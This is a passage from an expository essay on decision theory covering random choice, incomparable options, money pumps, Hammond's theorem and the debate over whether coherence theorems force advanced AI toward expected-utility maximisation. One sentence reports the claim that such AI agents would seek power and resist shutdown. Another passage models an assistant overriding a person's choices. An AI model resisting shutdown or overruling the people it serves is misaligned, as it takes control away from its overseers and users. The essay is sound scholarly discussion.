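An agent may also randomise because it prefers a mixture of the options to any single one. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that has preferences over lotteries and picks from each menu with whatever probabilities produce the lottery it likes best. The paper shows that if such an agent's choices are random, they must violate regularity.

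We can see why from the earlier example of three options that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) under two utility functions. Suppose a cautious agent wants to make its lower expected score as high as possible. If only the first option and the compromise are available, it always takes the compromise, because any chance of the first option reduces its expected score under the second function. When we add the second option, the agent does best by picking each extreme half the time, which gives an expected score of 0.5 under both functions. Adding the second option raises the probability of the first from 0 to 1/2 because the two are complements, each making up for the other's low score.

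No random utility model allows a violation of regularity, but such a violation doesn't prove that an agent randomises on purpose, because the attraction effect also violates regularity. The two explanations differ when the agent never picks the added option. Suppose an agent randomises on purpose and has a single favourite lottery on each menu. If its favourite on the larger menu gives the added option probability 0, that lottery was also available on the smaller menu and must have been the favourite there too, so the agent's choice probabilities can't have changed. In the attraction effect, an added option can change people's choices even if they never pick it.

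The evidence that people randomise on purpose comes mainly from repeated choices. In an experiment published in 2017, Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same questions several times. A large majority varied their answers, even when they knew the questions would be repeated. A change of ranking is a hard way to explain this, since someone who knows she is answering the same question again could simply repeat her answer. Agranov and Ortoleva also point out that people varied their choices in earlier experiments even when they got no feedback, and so could learn nothing by experimenting. They did so even when only one choice counted for payment, which removed the reason to spread bets across questions. But someone who can't compare the options might also change her answer, because she has no reason to stick to the first one.

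A more direct test would add a third option to the menu {A, B}, a coin toss between A and B for a small fee. An agent that draws an expected utility function for each choice would never pick the toss, because its expected utility before the fee is halfway between those of A and B. An agent that benefits from mixing A and B might pay for the toss if it couldn't randomise on its own. Paying would count against random expected utility, but an agent that makes errors or can't compare the three options might also pay.

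### Picking between incomparable options

The original aid program ranks project X⁺ above X but can't compare either with Y. It always picks X⁺ over X. If it tosses a fair coin when it can't compare two projects, it picks Y half the time against either of the others, and from all three it picks X⁺ and Y half the time each. Ok and Tserenjigmid use an example with the same probabilities to show that some random choices can't come from indifference. If the program were indifferent between Y and each of the other two projects, transitivity would require it to be indifferent between X⁺ and X.

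These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. The program always picks X⁺ over X and picks X over Y half the time, so the condition requires it to always pick X⁺ over Y, but it does so only half the time. Independent noise therefore can't explain the pattern. An even mixture of two rankings can, one ordered X⁺, X, Y from best to worst and the other ordered Y, X⁺, X. The other version of the program, which tosses a coin to decide which objective to follow, draws from these two rankings. The two programs have the same choice probabilities on every menu, even though the first has gaps in its preferences and the second has a complete ranking at every choice.

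In practice, a small improvement to an option may affect how often an agent picks it. In Amos Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, an agent picks a desirable feature at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates the options that lack it. It repeats this until the remaining options have the same features. Suppose A and B each have one feature of weight 10 and share none, while A⁺ has A's feature plus a bonus of weight 1. The agent picks A over B half the time and A⁺ over B about 52 per cent of the time (11/21). It always picks A⁺ over A, because the bonus is the only difference between them. These probabilities again violate strong stochastic transitivity. Tversky's agents are equivalent to agents that draw rankings at random, and Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that they also fit a model of picking between incomparable options.

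Their definition of this model is that there is a transitive, possibly incomplete preference such that the agent has a positive probability of picking exactly the undominated options on each menu. They prove that an agent fits it if and only if two conditions hold:

- If the agent sometimes picks x from a menu, it sometimes picks x from every smaller menu that contains x.
- If the agent sometimes picks x in a pairwise choice against each option that it sometimes picks from a menu containing x, it sometimes picks x from that menu.

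The second condition can distinguish arbitrary picking from a mixture of rankings. The café customer's two rankings both put tea in the middle, so she sometimes picks tea over coffee and sometimes picks tea over juice, but she never picks tea when all three drinks are available. If she were picking arbitrarily between undominated drinks, she would sometimes pick tea from the full menu, since neither coffee nor juice dominates it.

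This test has two weaknesses. First, it is hard to show that an agent never picks an option. If the customer picked tea from the full menu 5 per cent of the time, she would still have a 36 per cent chance of not picking it in 20 choices. Second, the test assumes that an agent with incomplete preferences accepts every undominated option. If the customer followed E-admissibility instead, with one utility function for each of her two rankings, she would reject tea from the full menu because it is not best under either function. She would then choose as if she were drawing rankings at random.

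Arbitrary picking can also look like noise. In another of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples, three options have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the agent adds an independent error of either −0.7 or 0.7 to each. It sometimes picks the first option over the second, because the errors can raise the first score to 1.7 and lower the second to 1.3. It sometimes picks the second over the third for the same reason. But it never picks the first over the third, because the third score is always at least 2.3. An agent with no errors would make choices of the same kind if it strictly preferred one option to another only when the first scored more than 1.4 higher, and otherwise picked arbitrarily. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that the two descriptions match whenever the errors are bounded and each option can receive any of the possible errors, whatever errors the others receive.

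Under their definition, it doesn't matter how often the agent picks an option, as long as the probability is positive. So an agent that picks x over y 99 per cent of the time counts as having no strict preference between them, although it more plausibly prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that an agent is picking arbitrarily between undominated options.

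### When people have to choose

Developers who collect preference data usually make a person choose between two answers even when the person can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues calculate how a rational person's forced choices appear to a system that learns from them. They suppose the person has two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, and makes a forced choice by weighting them. She intends to give u₁ a weight of t, but the weight w she uses varies randomly around t from one choice to the next.

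If x exceeds y by d₁ under the first function and by d₂ under the second, the weighted difference is wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂. Its average is td₁ + (1 − t)d₂, and its standard deviation is τ|d₁ − d₂|, where τ now stands for the standard deviation of w. If w is roughly normally distributed, then

P(x, y) ≈ Φ((td₁ + (1 − t)d₂) / (τ|d₁ − d₂|))

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The formula resembles Thurstone's, except that the amount of noise depends on the pair. It is greatest when the two utility functions strongly disagree about the difference between the options.

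Suppose t is 1/2, τ is 0.1, A scores (10, 0) and B scores (0, 10). The person picks each half the time. Now let A⁺ score (10.5, 0.5). She always picks A⁺ over A, because it is half a point better whatever weights she uses. But she picks A⁺ over B only about 60 per cent of the time, even though her intended weights also put A⁺ half a point ahead of B. A model with the same noise for every pair can't fit both facts, because if half a point is enough for her to pick A⁺ over A every time, it is also enough for her to pick A⁺ over B every time.

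Because the person uses a new set of weights for each choice, she is in effect drawing a ranking at random. When she is forced to choose, her choices can therefore fit a random utility model even though her preferences are incomplete, and an observer can't tell from the choices that they are incomplete.

Benavoli and colleagues study what an AI assistant would do with this information. In their model, the assistant can carry out an action immediately, do nothing, or let the person decide. They show that an assistant that is certain of a person's utilities but sees her choices as noisy never does best by letting her decide. Suppose it regards the average of the two functions as her true utility. It then expects her to pick B over A⁺ 40 per cent of the time and to lose half a point each time. Letting her decide would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant chooses A⁺ itself. An assistant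 that is uncertain about her utilities may still do better by letting her decide, because her choice would give it information about them.

They conclude that the usual way of aligning AI systems with human preferences is flawed from the start, because it doesn't let people report that they can't compare two answers. How much this matters depends on how often people have to judge such pairs, and the argument also assumes that people choose in such cases by using random weights. But the example does show that the assistant can't assume picking B is a mistake, because it is one only if the average of the two utility functions is the person's real utility. If she has no settled view about the weights, A⁺ and B are incomparable for her, and the assistant has no grounds for overruling her when she picks B. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the assistant keeps the two utilities separate and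 the person makes no errors, it can do no better for her than let her decide.

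## Consistency over time for cyclic and random preferences

When an agent makes several choices in a row, each one affects which options it has later, and the agent may want to change course partway through. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it chose at the start. Whether an agent with cyclic or random preferences loses anything over time depends largely on how it plans.

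### Four ways to plan

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a new professor in 1955 choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for rank.

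She holds contract A. The dean offers to swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A, and charges $20 each time. If she accepts every offer, she ends up with A again and $60 less. This standard money pump assumes that she prefers each new contract enough to pay $20 for it. Gustafsson argues that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another should be willing to pay at least some small amount for it, so the dean only has to set the fee low enough.

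Whether she accepts depends on how she plans:

- A myopic agent treats each offer as if it were the only choice it will ever make. It accepts all three and loses $60.
- A naive agent compares everything it could end up with, picks a plan, and repeats this at each step without asking whether it will stick to the plan. It would never plan to get A for $60, since it can keep A for free. But it might plan to get B for $40. Once it has B, it prefers to pay another $20 for A, so it abandons its plan and also loses $60.
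- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. It knows that it would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with A and $60 less. It prefers to keep C, having paid $20, so it would refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a choice between A and C for $20, and it accepts.
- A resolute agent picks a plan as the naive agent does, but carries it out even if it would later prefer to do something else. For example, it might plan to refuse every offer, and then do so.

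The sophisticated agent pays one fee for a contract it prefers to the one it had, so the dean has not exploited it. It is also dynamically consistent, because it only considers plans it expects to carry out.

### Pumps that work despite foresight

Edward McClennen claimed that money pumps work only on myopic agents. Rabinowicz also claimed this before he discovered, in 1997, a pump that works on sophisticated agents. *Money pump with foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) showed that the claim is wrong.

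In this version, the dean makes three offers in total and repeats any offer that the professor refuses. She would accept the third offer whatever it was, because it always offers her a contract she prefers to the one she has. Working backwards from there:

- If she accepts the first offer, she has C and the dean offers her B. Accepting leads to A for a total of $60. If she refuses, the dean repeats the offer and she ends up with B for $40. She prefers A for $60, so she accepts.
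- If she refuses the first offer, the dean offers her C again. Accepting leads to B for $40, and refusing leads to C for $20. She prefers B for $40, so she accepts.

The first offer is therefore a choice between A for $60 and B for $40. She accepts it and goes all the way round the cycle, even though she foresaw that she would.

This argument assumes that she trusts herself to choose rationally even after a mistake. Suppose instead she expects that if she accepted the first offer and refused the second, she would foolishly refuse the third and keep C. She would then prefer to refuse the second offer, so accepting the first would lead to C for $20, whereas refusing it would lead to B for $40. She prefers B, so she refuses the first offer. A rational person could expect this foolish choice of herself, because it could only happen after she had wrongly accepted the first offer.

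*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this problem with a pump in which accepting any offer ends the negotiations. The dean first offers to leave the professor with contract A and make no more offers if she pays him $20. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B for free, and if she refuses again, he offers to swap A for C for free. She would accept C at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and she would choose B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and keeping A for $20, and she pays to keep the contract she already has.

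Here she needs to trust herself only at stages she can reach without making a mistake. If she could reach the last offer without a mistake, she would take C, but then she should have taken B at the second offer, so reaching the last offer was a mistake. Similarly, if she could reach the second offer without a mistake, she would take B, but then she should have paid the $20. According to Gustafsson, a longer version could make her pay more than a million dollars, as long as her preferences stay cyclic when she receives a little money along with each contract.

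| Pump | Who loses money | What the pump requires of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Three swaps in a circle | Myopic and naive agents | It doesn't predict its own choices |
| Repeated offers | Sophisticated agents | It trusts itself even after a mistake, and its choices ignore the past |
| Paying at the start | Sophisticated agents | It trusts itself as long as it has made no mistake, and its choices ignore the past |

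The dean can send a myopic professor round the circle many times only if she forgets the earlier rounds or doesn't learn from them. The two later pumps work even on someone with a perfect memory, but only if what she remembers doesn't affect her choice. Gustafsson calls this assumption decision-tree separability, meaning that what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still do from there.

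### Sticking to a plan

A resolute agent rejects separability. Having planned to refuse every offer, the professor refuses C at the last offer because of her plan, although she prefers C to A. Gustafsson considers several accounts of how this could be rational and rejects them all:

- She might act against her preferences. But her preferences already take into account everything she cares about, so she would have no reason to do this.
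- She might change her preferences when she adopts the plan. But if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid losing money, this supports the view that they were irrational.
- She might make herself unable to accept later offers. But that is an extra option, which the original problem didn't include, and the dean could charge her for using it.
- She might care about keeping to her plan, or about not being someone's money pump. Gustafsson replies that once she can no longer keep A for free, that opportunity is a sunk cost, and it is irrational to care about it for its own sake.

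These objections concern whether a resolute agent is rational, but they don't prevent anyone from building one. A program can pick a plan once and follow it without reconsidering, and the dean can't money-pump it. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but he argues that rationality doesn't require agents to be resolute. He also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

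An agent that chooses a maximal lottery needs to be resolute too, because it will want to swap whatever option the lottery gives it. In the earlier example, the lottery gave a, b and c with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. If the agent always swaps for the option that beats the one it has, it ends up with c, a and b with those probabilities respectively. But the maximal lottery ties with each option, so the agent is indifferent between the lottery it chose and the one it gets by swapping, and if each swap has a small fee, it pays the fee without gaining anything.

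### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, reached a more general conclusion without mentioning fees. He considered decision trees, which are diagrams of all the choices and chance events an agent may face, in order. Put simply, his theorem has three premises:

1. The agent has some way of choosing in every finite decision tree.
2. At each point in a tree, the agent chooses as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
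3. The outcomes the agent is willing to end up with depend only on which outcomes the tree makes available, and not on the order of the choices.

Hammond calls behaviour "consequentialist" if it meets the third premise. He proved that if an agent meets all three premises, its choices reveal a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If its choices also satisfy a continuity condition, it maximises expected utility.

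The ranking follows from the theorem about alpha and beta. Let F be a menu that contains a smaller menu G. In a tree where the agent can reach the options in G only by first moving on to a second stage, it accepts at that stage exactly the options it would accept from G alone. So if it accepts any options in G when choosing from F, those must be exactly the options it accepts from G alone. This implies both alpha and beta, which together guarantee a complete and transitive ranking.

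For independence, suppose the agent prefers A to B. In one tree, with probability p it gets to choose between A and B, and otherwise it gets C. It would choose A, so it gets the lottery pA + (1 − p)C. By the third premise, it must also choose this lottery over pB + (1 − p)C in a direct choice between the two.

An agent that violates independence can be exploited even if its preferences are complete and transitive and it foresees its own later choices. In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She has a ticket that, with probability 2/3, gives her a 1/2 chance of $3 million, so her overall chance of $3 million is 1/3. An exploiter offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses and then gets the 1/2 chance, he will offer her $1 million for it. She knows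 she would accept, so refusing to pay gives her a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She prefers her original ticket, even minus the fee, so she pays to keep it.

An agent can escape Hammond's conclusion only by violating one of his premises. The sophisticated agent violates the third. Suppose it prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. If it can take a now or choose between b and c later, it expects to choose b later, so it takes a. If it can take c now or choose between a and b later, it takes c. If it can take b now or choose between a and c later, it takes b. Whoever sets the order of the choices therefore determines the outcome. The naive agent violates the same premise, because a series of swaps can leave it with A for $60, which it would never pick from a list of all the possible results.

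The resolute agent violates the second premise because its choices depend on the plan it made earlier. The first premise fails for an agent that cares how it reached an outcome. If "A after refusing C" is a different outcome from A, it can't appear in a tree where nobody offers C, so some of the trees in the proof are impossible.

Hammond later proved a version that also holds in reverse, with completeness, transitivity and independence among the necessary and sufficient conditions. But an agent loses money only if it faces a tree that exploits its preferences. Gustafsson accepts this. He holds that preferences are irrational if they would lead to exploitation in even one possible situation, however unlikely, and he doesn't claim that acyclic preferences are useful. His argument therefore doesn't show how often an agent with cyclic preferences would lose money in practice. The money pump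 against incomplete preferences, which the next section covers, relies on further premises.

### Rankings that change between choices

An agent can pay for many swaps without ever having a cyclic preference. Suppose an agent starts with option A and can pay a small fee in each of 100 rounds to swap A for B or B for A. At the start of each round, it draws one of two rankings with equal probability, A above B or B above A. On average, it wants to swap in half of the rounds and pays 50 fees. If it instead draws a ranking once and keeps it, it pays at most one fee, and half a fee on average.

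In any single round, the two agents are equally likely to want A, but they differ in how long their rankings last. If an agent redraws its ranking with probability r before each later round, the ranking changes with probability r/2 each time. The agent therefore pays 1/2 + 99r/2 fees on average, or about 5.5 when r is 10 per cent.

An agent that usually picks the better option may also often pay to switch. The Boltzmann agent from the first section picks Cardiff over Bangkok 62 per cent of the time when β is 2. If it chooses again in each round and the switching fee is too small to affect its choices, it will switch about 47 times in 100 rounds. When β is 10, it picks Cardiff 92 per cent of the time and switches about 14 times.

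Whether the fees are wasted depends on when the agent uses the option. If only the final option matters, the agent could wait until the last round and swap then if it wants to. It would end up with the same option and pay at most one fee, so it wastes money if it swaps more than once. But if the agent uses the option in every round, like someone who has a drink each morning, each fee buys something it wants at the time.

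### What earlier choices reveal

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, study agents that maximise a utility function that may change at random from one period to the next. Earlier choices help to predict later ones, because they carry information about tastes that may last. For example, someone who voted Republican in 2016 was more likely than a Democratic voter to vote Republican in 2020. Under this model, the probability that an agent picks y from a second menu after picking x from a first is

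P(y is best in period 2, given that x was best in period 1)

Repeated choices can therefore distinguish agents that look the same in any single round. When our agents choose freely between A and B, the one that redraws its ranking every round picks A half the time, whatever it picked before. After picking A, the one that redraws with probability 10 per cent picks A again 95 per cent of the time, and the one that never redraws always picks A again.

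The model also limits how later choices can depend on the past. In one of Frick and colleagues' examples, two shops have customers with the same mix of changing tastes. Both sell ordinary milk and a brand of organic milk, and one week the second shop also sells another organic brand. That week, 80 per cent of the customers at each shop buy ordinary milk. The next week, both shops sell only the original two milks, and the model requires that customers who bought ordinary milk the week before buy each in the same proportions at both shops. The extra brand didn't attract anyone away from ordinary milk, so buying ordinary milk gave the same information about a customer's tastes at either shop. If seeing the extra brand affected what people bought a week later, the model would be wrong.

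Ignoring earlier choices can make consistent agents look inconsistent. In another example, parents first choose a school and then after-school care. At school 1, they can choose care at home, a private centre or the school's own programme, and 30 per cent choose the private centre. School 2 has no programme of its own, and only 20 per cent of its parents choose the private centre. This seems to violate regularity, because the private centre is less popular when parents have fewer options. But the parents at the two schools may have different tastes, which may be why they chose different schools.

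To test regularity, we need to know what parents who chose school 1 would do with a smaller menu that lacks its programme. We can learn this from a lottery for places, by observing the choices of parents who apply to school 1, lose and have to use school 2. If parents maximise expected utility, their chance of winning shouldn't affect this result, because applying reveals the same preference whatever the odds.

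Frick and colleagues prove that the model fits if and only if these two kinds of limit hold, along with a continuity condition and Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions after every history of choices. The basic model doesn't allow for habits, where using an option changes the agent's taste for it.

In the general model, an agent need not foresee its own changes of taste. Frick and colleagues also describe one that does. It values today's consumption z and tomorrow's menu A at

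u(z) + δ E[max U(x)]

where the maximum is over the options x in A, U is tomorrow's utility function and δ is a discount factor. The café customer from earlier ranks coffee, tea and juice in that order on 60 per cent of mornings and in the reverse order on the rest. Suppose her best drink each morning has a utility of 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0. The evening before, a menu with only coffee is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her before discounting, but a menu with coffee and juice is worth 2. She would therefore pay to keep juice on the menu, even if she preferred coffee that evening.

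### Noise at every step

In the recursive logit model, an agent uses Luce's rule at every step and takes its later random choices into account. Suppose action a earns reward r(a) and leads to state s(a). Its value is Q(a) = r(a) + γV(s(a)), where γ is the discount factor and V is the value of a state. The agent picks a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), and the value of its current state is

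V = τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ)

where the sum covers every available action. The same equations describe entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which gives an agent the entropy bonus from the last section at every step. With that bonus, Q(a) − τ log p(a) is the same for every action when the probabilities p(a) are optimal. That common value is V, and since the probabilities add up to 1, it must equal the formula above. Economists get the same equations by adding independent Gumbel noise with an average of zero to the value of each action.

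Oddly, an agent in this model gains from having more copies of the same option, because a state where n actions all have value q is worth q + τ log n. Suppose τ is 1/2, γ is 1, and one road leads to a station with a train to Cardiff, worth 1, while a second road leads to a station with a train to Bangkok, worth 0.75. The agent takes the second road 38 per cent of the time. If we add another, identical train to Bangkok, that station is worth 0.75 + 0.5 × log 2 = 1.10, and the agent takes the second road 55 per cent of the time. This is the red and blue bus problem again, except that the duplicates now affect a choice the agent makes before it reaches them.

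*Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) shows that an additional option always adds value in the standard version of this model. That makes sense if each option has its own independent changes in value, but not if the options are the same train under two names. The paper's more general model adds a parameter for the advantages and disadvantages of larger menus. We can remove the bonus for duplicates by subtracting τ log n from the value of a menu with n options, so that any number of identical trains to Bangkok is worth 3/4. But adding a train to Amsterdam, worth 0, to the Cardiff station would then lower that station's value from 1 to 0.72. Fudenberg and Strzalecki call this choice aversion, meaning that an agent prefers to remove options whose value is below some threshold.

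Noise in each action can also make an agent decide too early. Suppose the agent will get A or B tomorrow, each worth 1. Today it can commit to A, commit to B, or leave the choice until tomorrow. Waiting has no penalty and lets the agent choose after seeing tomorrow's noise. But if γ is 0.9 and τ is 1/2, it waits only 48 per cent of the time, because each way of committing has its own noise today, while the agent discounts the benefit of tomorrow's noise. Frick and colleagues prove that agents of this kind commit early more often than not, even when waiting has no penalty and they could learn more about their payoffs by doing so. Their model avoids the problem by attaching noise only to what the agent consumes, so that choosing a menu adds no noise of its own.

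## Incomplete preferences over time and the dispute about coherence theorems

The professor with cyclic preferences lost money because she preferred each contract the dean offered to the one she had. An agent with incomplete preferences can also end up worse off after a series of swaps, but its preferences don't require it to accept them. AI researchers disagree about whether the risk of such losses will push capable agents towards complete preferences, and so towards maximising expected utility.

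### The coherence argument

In *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out an argument that writers on AI risk have used for about fifteen years:

1. According to certain "coherence theorems", an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
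3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

A dominated strategy is a plan that is sure to turn out worse, by the agent's own preferences, than some other available plan. Writers who accept the argument often add that expected utility maximisers are likely to seek power and resist being shut down. Shah objected to this last step, as covered earlier, while Thornley objects to the first premise. That premise is worth disputing only if utility depends on the outcomes the agent trades, because a utility function over whole histories would fit almost any agent.

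Thornley traces the premise to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley mainly criticizes Omohundro for overlooking completeness and so assuming that preferences without cycles must rank every pair of options. The aid program is a counterexample. Project X teaches two people to read, and project Y helps two people reach sixty. The program's preferences contain no cycles, but it ranks neither project at least as high as the other.

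### What the theorems establish

Thornley checked the theorems that people usually cite.

| Theorem | Conclusion | Is it about dominated strategies? | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms | No | One of the axioms |
| Savage | Preferences that satisfy a longer list of axioms fit expected utility, with probabilities derived from the preferences | No | Part of the first axiom |
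| Dutch book | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability | Yes | Not derived, since the result constrains only beliefs |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | No | Not derived, since the result constrains only beliefs |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Yes | Assumed |

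The aid program violates completeness, but neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's implies that it will lose anything. Showing that it will would require a separate argument.

The complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise. Suppose one policy earns 10 if it rains and 0 if it is dry, a second earns 0 if it rains and 10 if it is dry, and a third earns 4 either way. Tossing a coin between the first two gives an expected payoff of 5 whether or not it rains, so the third policy is dominated. The third policy also never maximises expected utility, because whatever the probability of rain, one of the first two earns at least 5 on average. But the theorem starts with numerical payoffs, so it assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes. If one policy led to X when it rained and another led to Y, the aid program could not rank their outcomes in the rain.

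Much of the discussion was about the word "theorem". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Thornley's post appeared, objected in the comments that the cited theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence, so the post's title is wrong. Thornley replied that people can use the term "coherence theorems" however they like, but then either the first premise is false or it no longer supports the conclusion. He is right, because if the term covers von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, coherence theorems exist, but the argument still lacks a step from incomplete preferences to losses.

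Habryka also doubted that the writers Thornley quotes had made such a strong claim. Grace, for example, wrote that agents that don't maximise expected utility make worse choices in at least some situations, "though they may not arise". Thornley replied that he rejects even this weaker claim, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies in every situation.

Habryka's more substantial point was that completeness seems quite reasonable. He asked for a concrete example of a highly capable and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem very dumb. Thornley said he was working on one. Another commenter suggested that a system might leave gaps in its preferences because ranking every possible trade would take too much computation. A third thought that complete preferences were a narrow target among the preferences a mind could have.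 Counting gives this some support, since 13 of the 29 transitive ways to rank three options are complete, and 541 of the 6,942 ways to rank five. But we can't infer from these counts which rankings training will produce.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

The missing step would be a money pump that works on any agent with incomplete preferences. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. Suppose the aid program holds X. It can swap X for Y, and then Y for X⁻, which teaches only one person to read. Y is incomparable with both X and X⁻, so the program may accept both swaps. It would then have X⁻, although it prefers X and could have kept it. If it tosses a fair coin at each offer, this happens a quarter of the time.

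Thornley points out that this pump is non-forcing, since the program could refuse either swap without acting against its preferences. He proposes a rule that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Once the program has given up X, the rule forbids X⁻, so it keeps Y.

The rule never makes an agent act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up X to reach a choice between P and Q. The rule could conflict with the agent's preferences only if the agent preferred P to Q and the rule excluded P. The rule excludes P only if the agent prefers X to P, and by transitivity the agent then prefers X to Q as well. Both options are worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this would have kept X.

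The resolute professor had to refuse a contract she preferred in order to stick to her plan, but the aid program only has to refuse a swap it has no preference for, using its past choice as a tie-breaker.

The rule requires the program to keep a record of options it has turned down. The record needn't be complete, because if it includes X, it doesn't also need to include options worse than X. But if X is lost from the record, the program can again end up with X⁻. A system that starts each session with no record of earlier ones couldn't follow the rule across sessions.

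Gustafsson's further argument against incomplete preferences relies on decision-tree separability, the assumption that past options don't affect what is rational now. Resolute agents reject this assumption. If it holds, choosing X⁻ over Y can't be irrational once X is gone. But giving up X and ending with X⁻ is irrational, and Gustafsson assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, so the mistake must have been giving up X. He concludes that rationality requires an agent to keep X whenever the alternative is a choice between X⁻ and Y, and he uses this requirement to construct a money pump that agents with incomplete preferences are forced into.

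Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced AI systems will do. Thornley notes that the prediction instead needs the premise that such systems' choices won't depend on options they can no longer reach. An agent that follows his rule is a counterexample, and it has a good reason to follow the rule because doing so prevents losses. Hammond's theorem derives completeness from a premise that the rule violates in the same way.

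Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and b to c, but has no view on how a compares with c. Its preferences violate transitivity but don't form a cycle, so the pumps from the last section don't apply to it.

### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalises the defence. It calls an agent invulnerable if nobody can force it into a sure loss, and if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences would allow it to. Under the paper's proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent identifies at each point the available plans that its preferences make acceptable. It may take any of these plans that was not worse, from an earlier point of view, than another of them.

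To decide which plans are acceptable, Petersen adapts a rule that Bradley calls Strong Maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent drops every option that is worse than another on the menu, then every option it considers equal to a dropped one. For example, suppose it prefers a to b and is indifferent between b and c, but has no view about a and c. Ordinary maximality accepts a and c, while Strong Maximality accepts only a. The two rules differ only when preferences aren't transitive. Bradley shows that Strong Maximality always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if its preferences satisfy strong acyclicity, which he calls Suzumura consistency. This condition rules out any cycle containing a strict preference.

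Petersen assumes strong acyclicity, a finite decision tree that the agent knows, and precise probabilities for chance events. Some of the proofs also require preferences to stay stable over time. The results depend on how the agent plans:

- A myopic agent that uses Strong Maximality can't be forced into a sure loss if there is no uncertainty. It may still wander into one, as the aid program does when it accepts both swaps.
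- A naive agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality is invulnerable if there is no uncertainty. This remains true under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- A sophisticated agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality is invulnerable even if those probabilities do depend on its plans, for example because someone has predicted its choices. Strong Maximality alone isn't enough for this agent.
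- A resolute agent is the easiest case, because it never carries out a plan that was worse from an earlier point of view.

The theorems refute the claim that every agent with incomplete preferences is liable to pursue dominated strategies, but they don't show that training would produce an agent that follows Petersen's rule.

### Committees with vetoes

In a 2019 post called *Why Subagents?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth described another way for such agents to avoid losses. He treated an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of utility maximisers, each of whom can veto any trade. Each utility function in a multi-utility representation corresponds to one member. The aid program's committee has one member who counts the people who learn to read and another who counts those who reach sixty. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) summarises the 2019 post and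 then criticises it.

The committee accepts a swap only if it prefers the new option, so it has to remember only what it currently holds. It can't be led from X to X⁻, because the member who counts readers vetoes the swap from X to Y. Wentworth's original example was an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, mushroom or anchovy. Nobody can exploit this agent, although no utility function over toppings describes it.

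But vetoes can make the committee miss a gain. Suppose that after swapping X for Y, the program could swap Y for X⁺, which teaches three people to read. The committee refuses to give up X, so it never gets X⁺. Thornley calls this a single-sweetening money pump, and the version that leads to X⁻ a single-souring one.

### Contracts that complete the preferences

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members would fix this problem by making a contract, an idea they credit to Nate Soares. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. Both like sausage most and cheese least. Of the other three toppings, John prefers pepperoni, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David prefers anchovy, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and they could get from mushroom to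 pepperoni if they accepted both swaps.

They could agree to give up these two vetoes. The pair would then have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But David may lose from the deal if he would get the chance to use his veto much more often than John would. Suppose 20 per cent of the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and 80 per cent of the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni.

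| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% |
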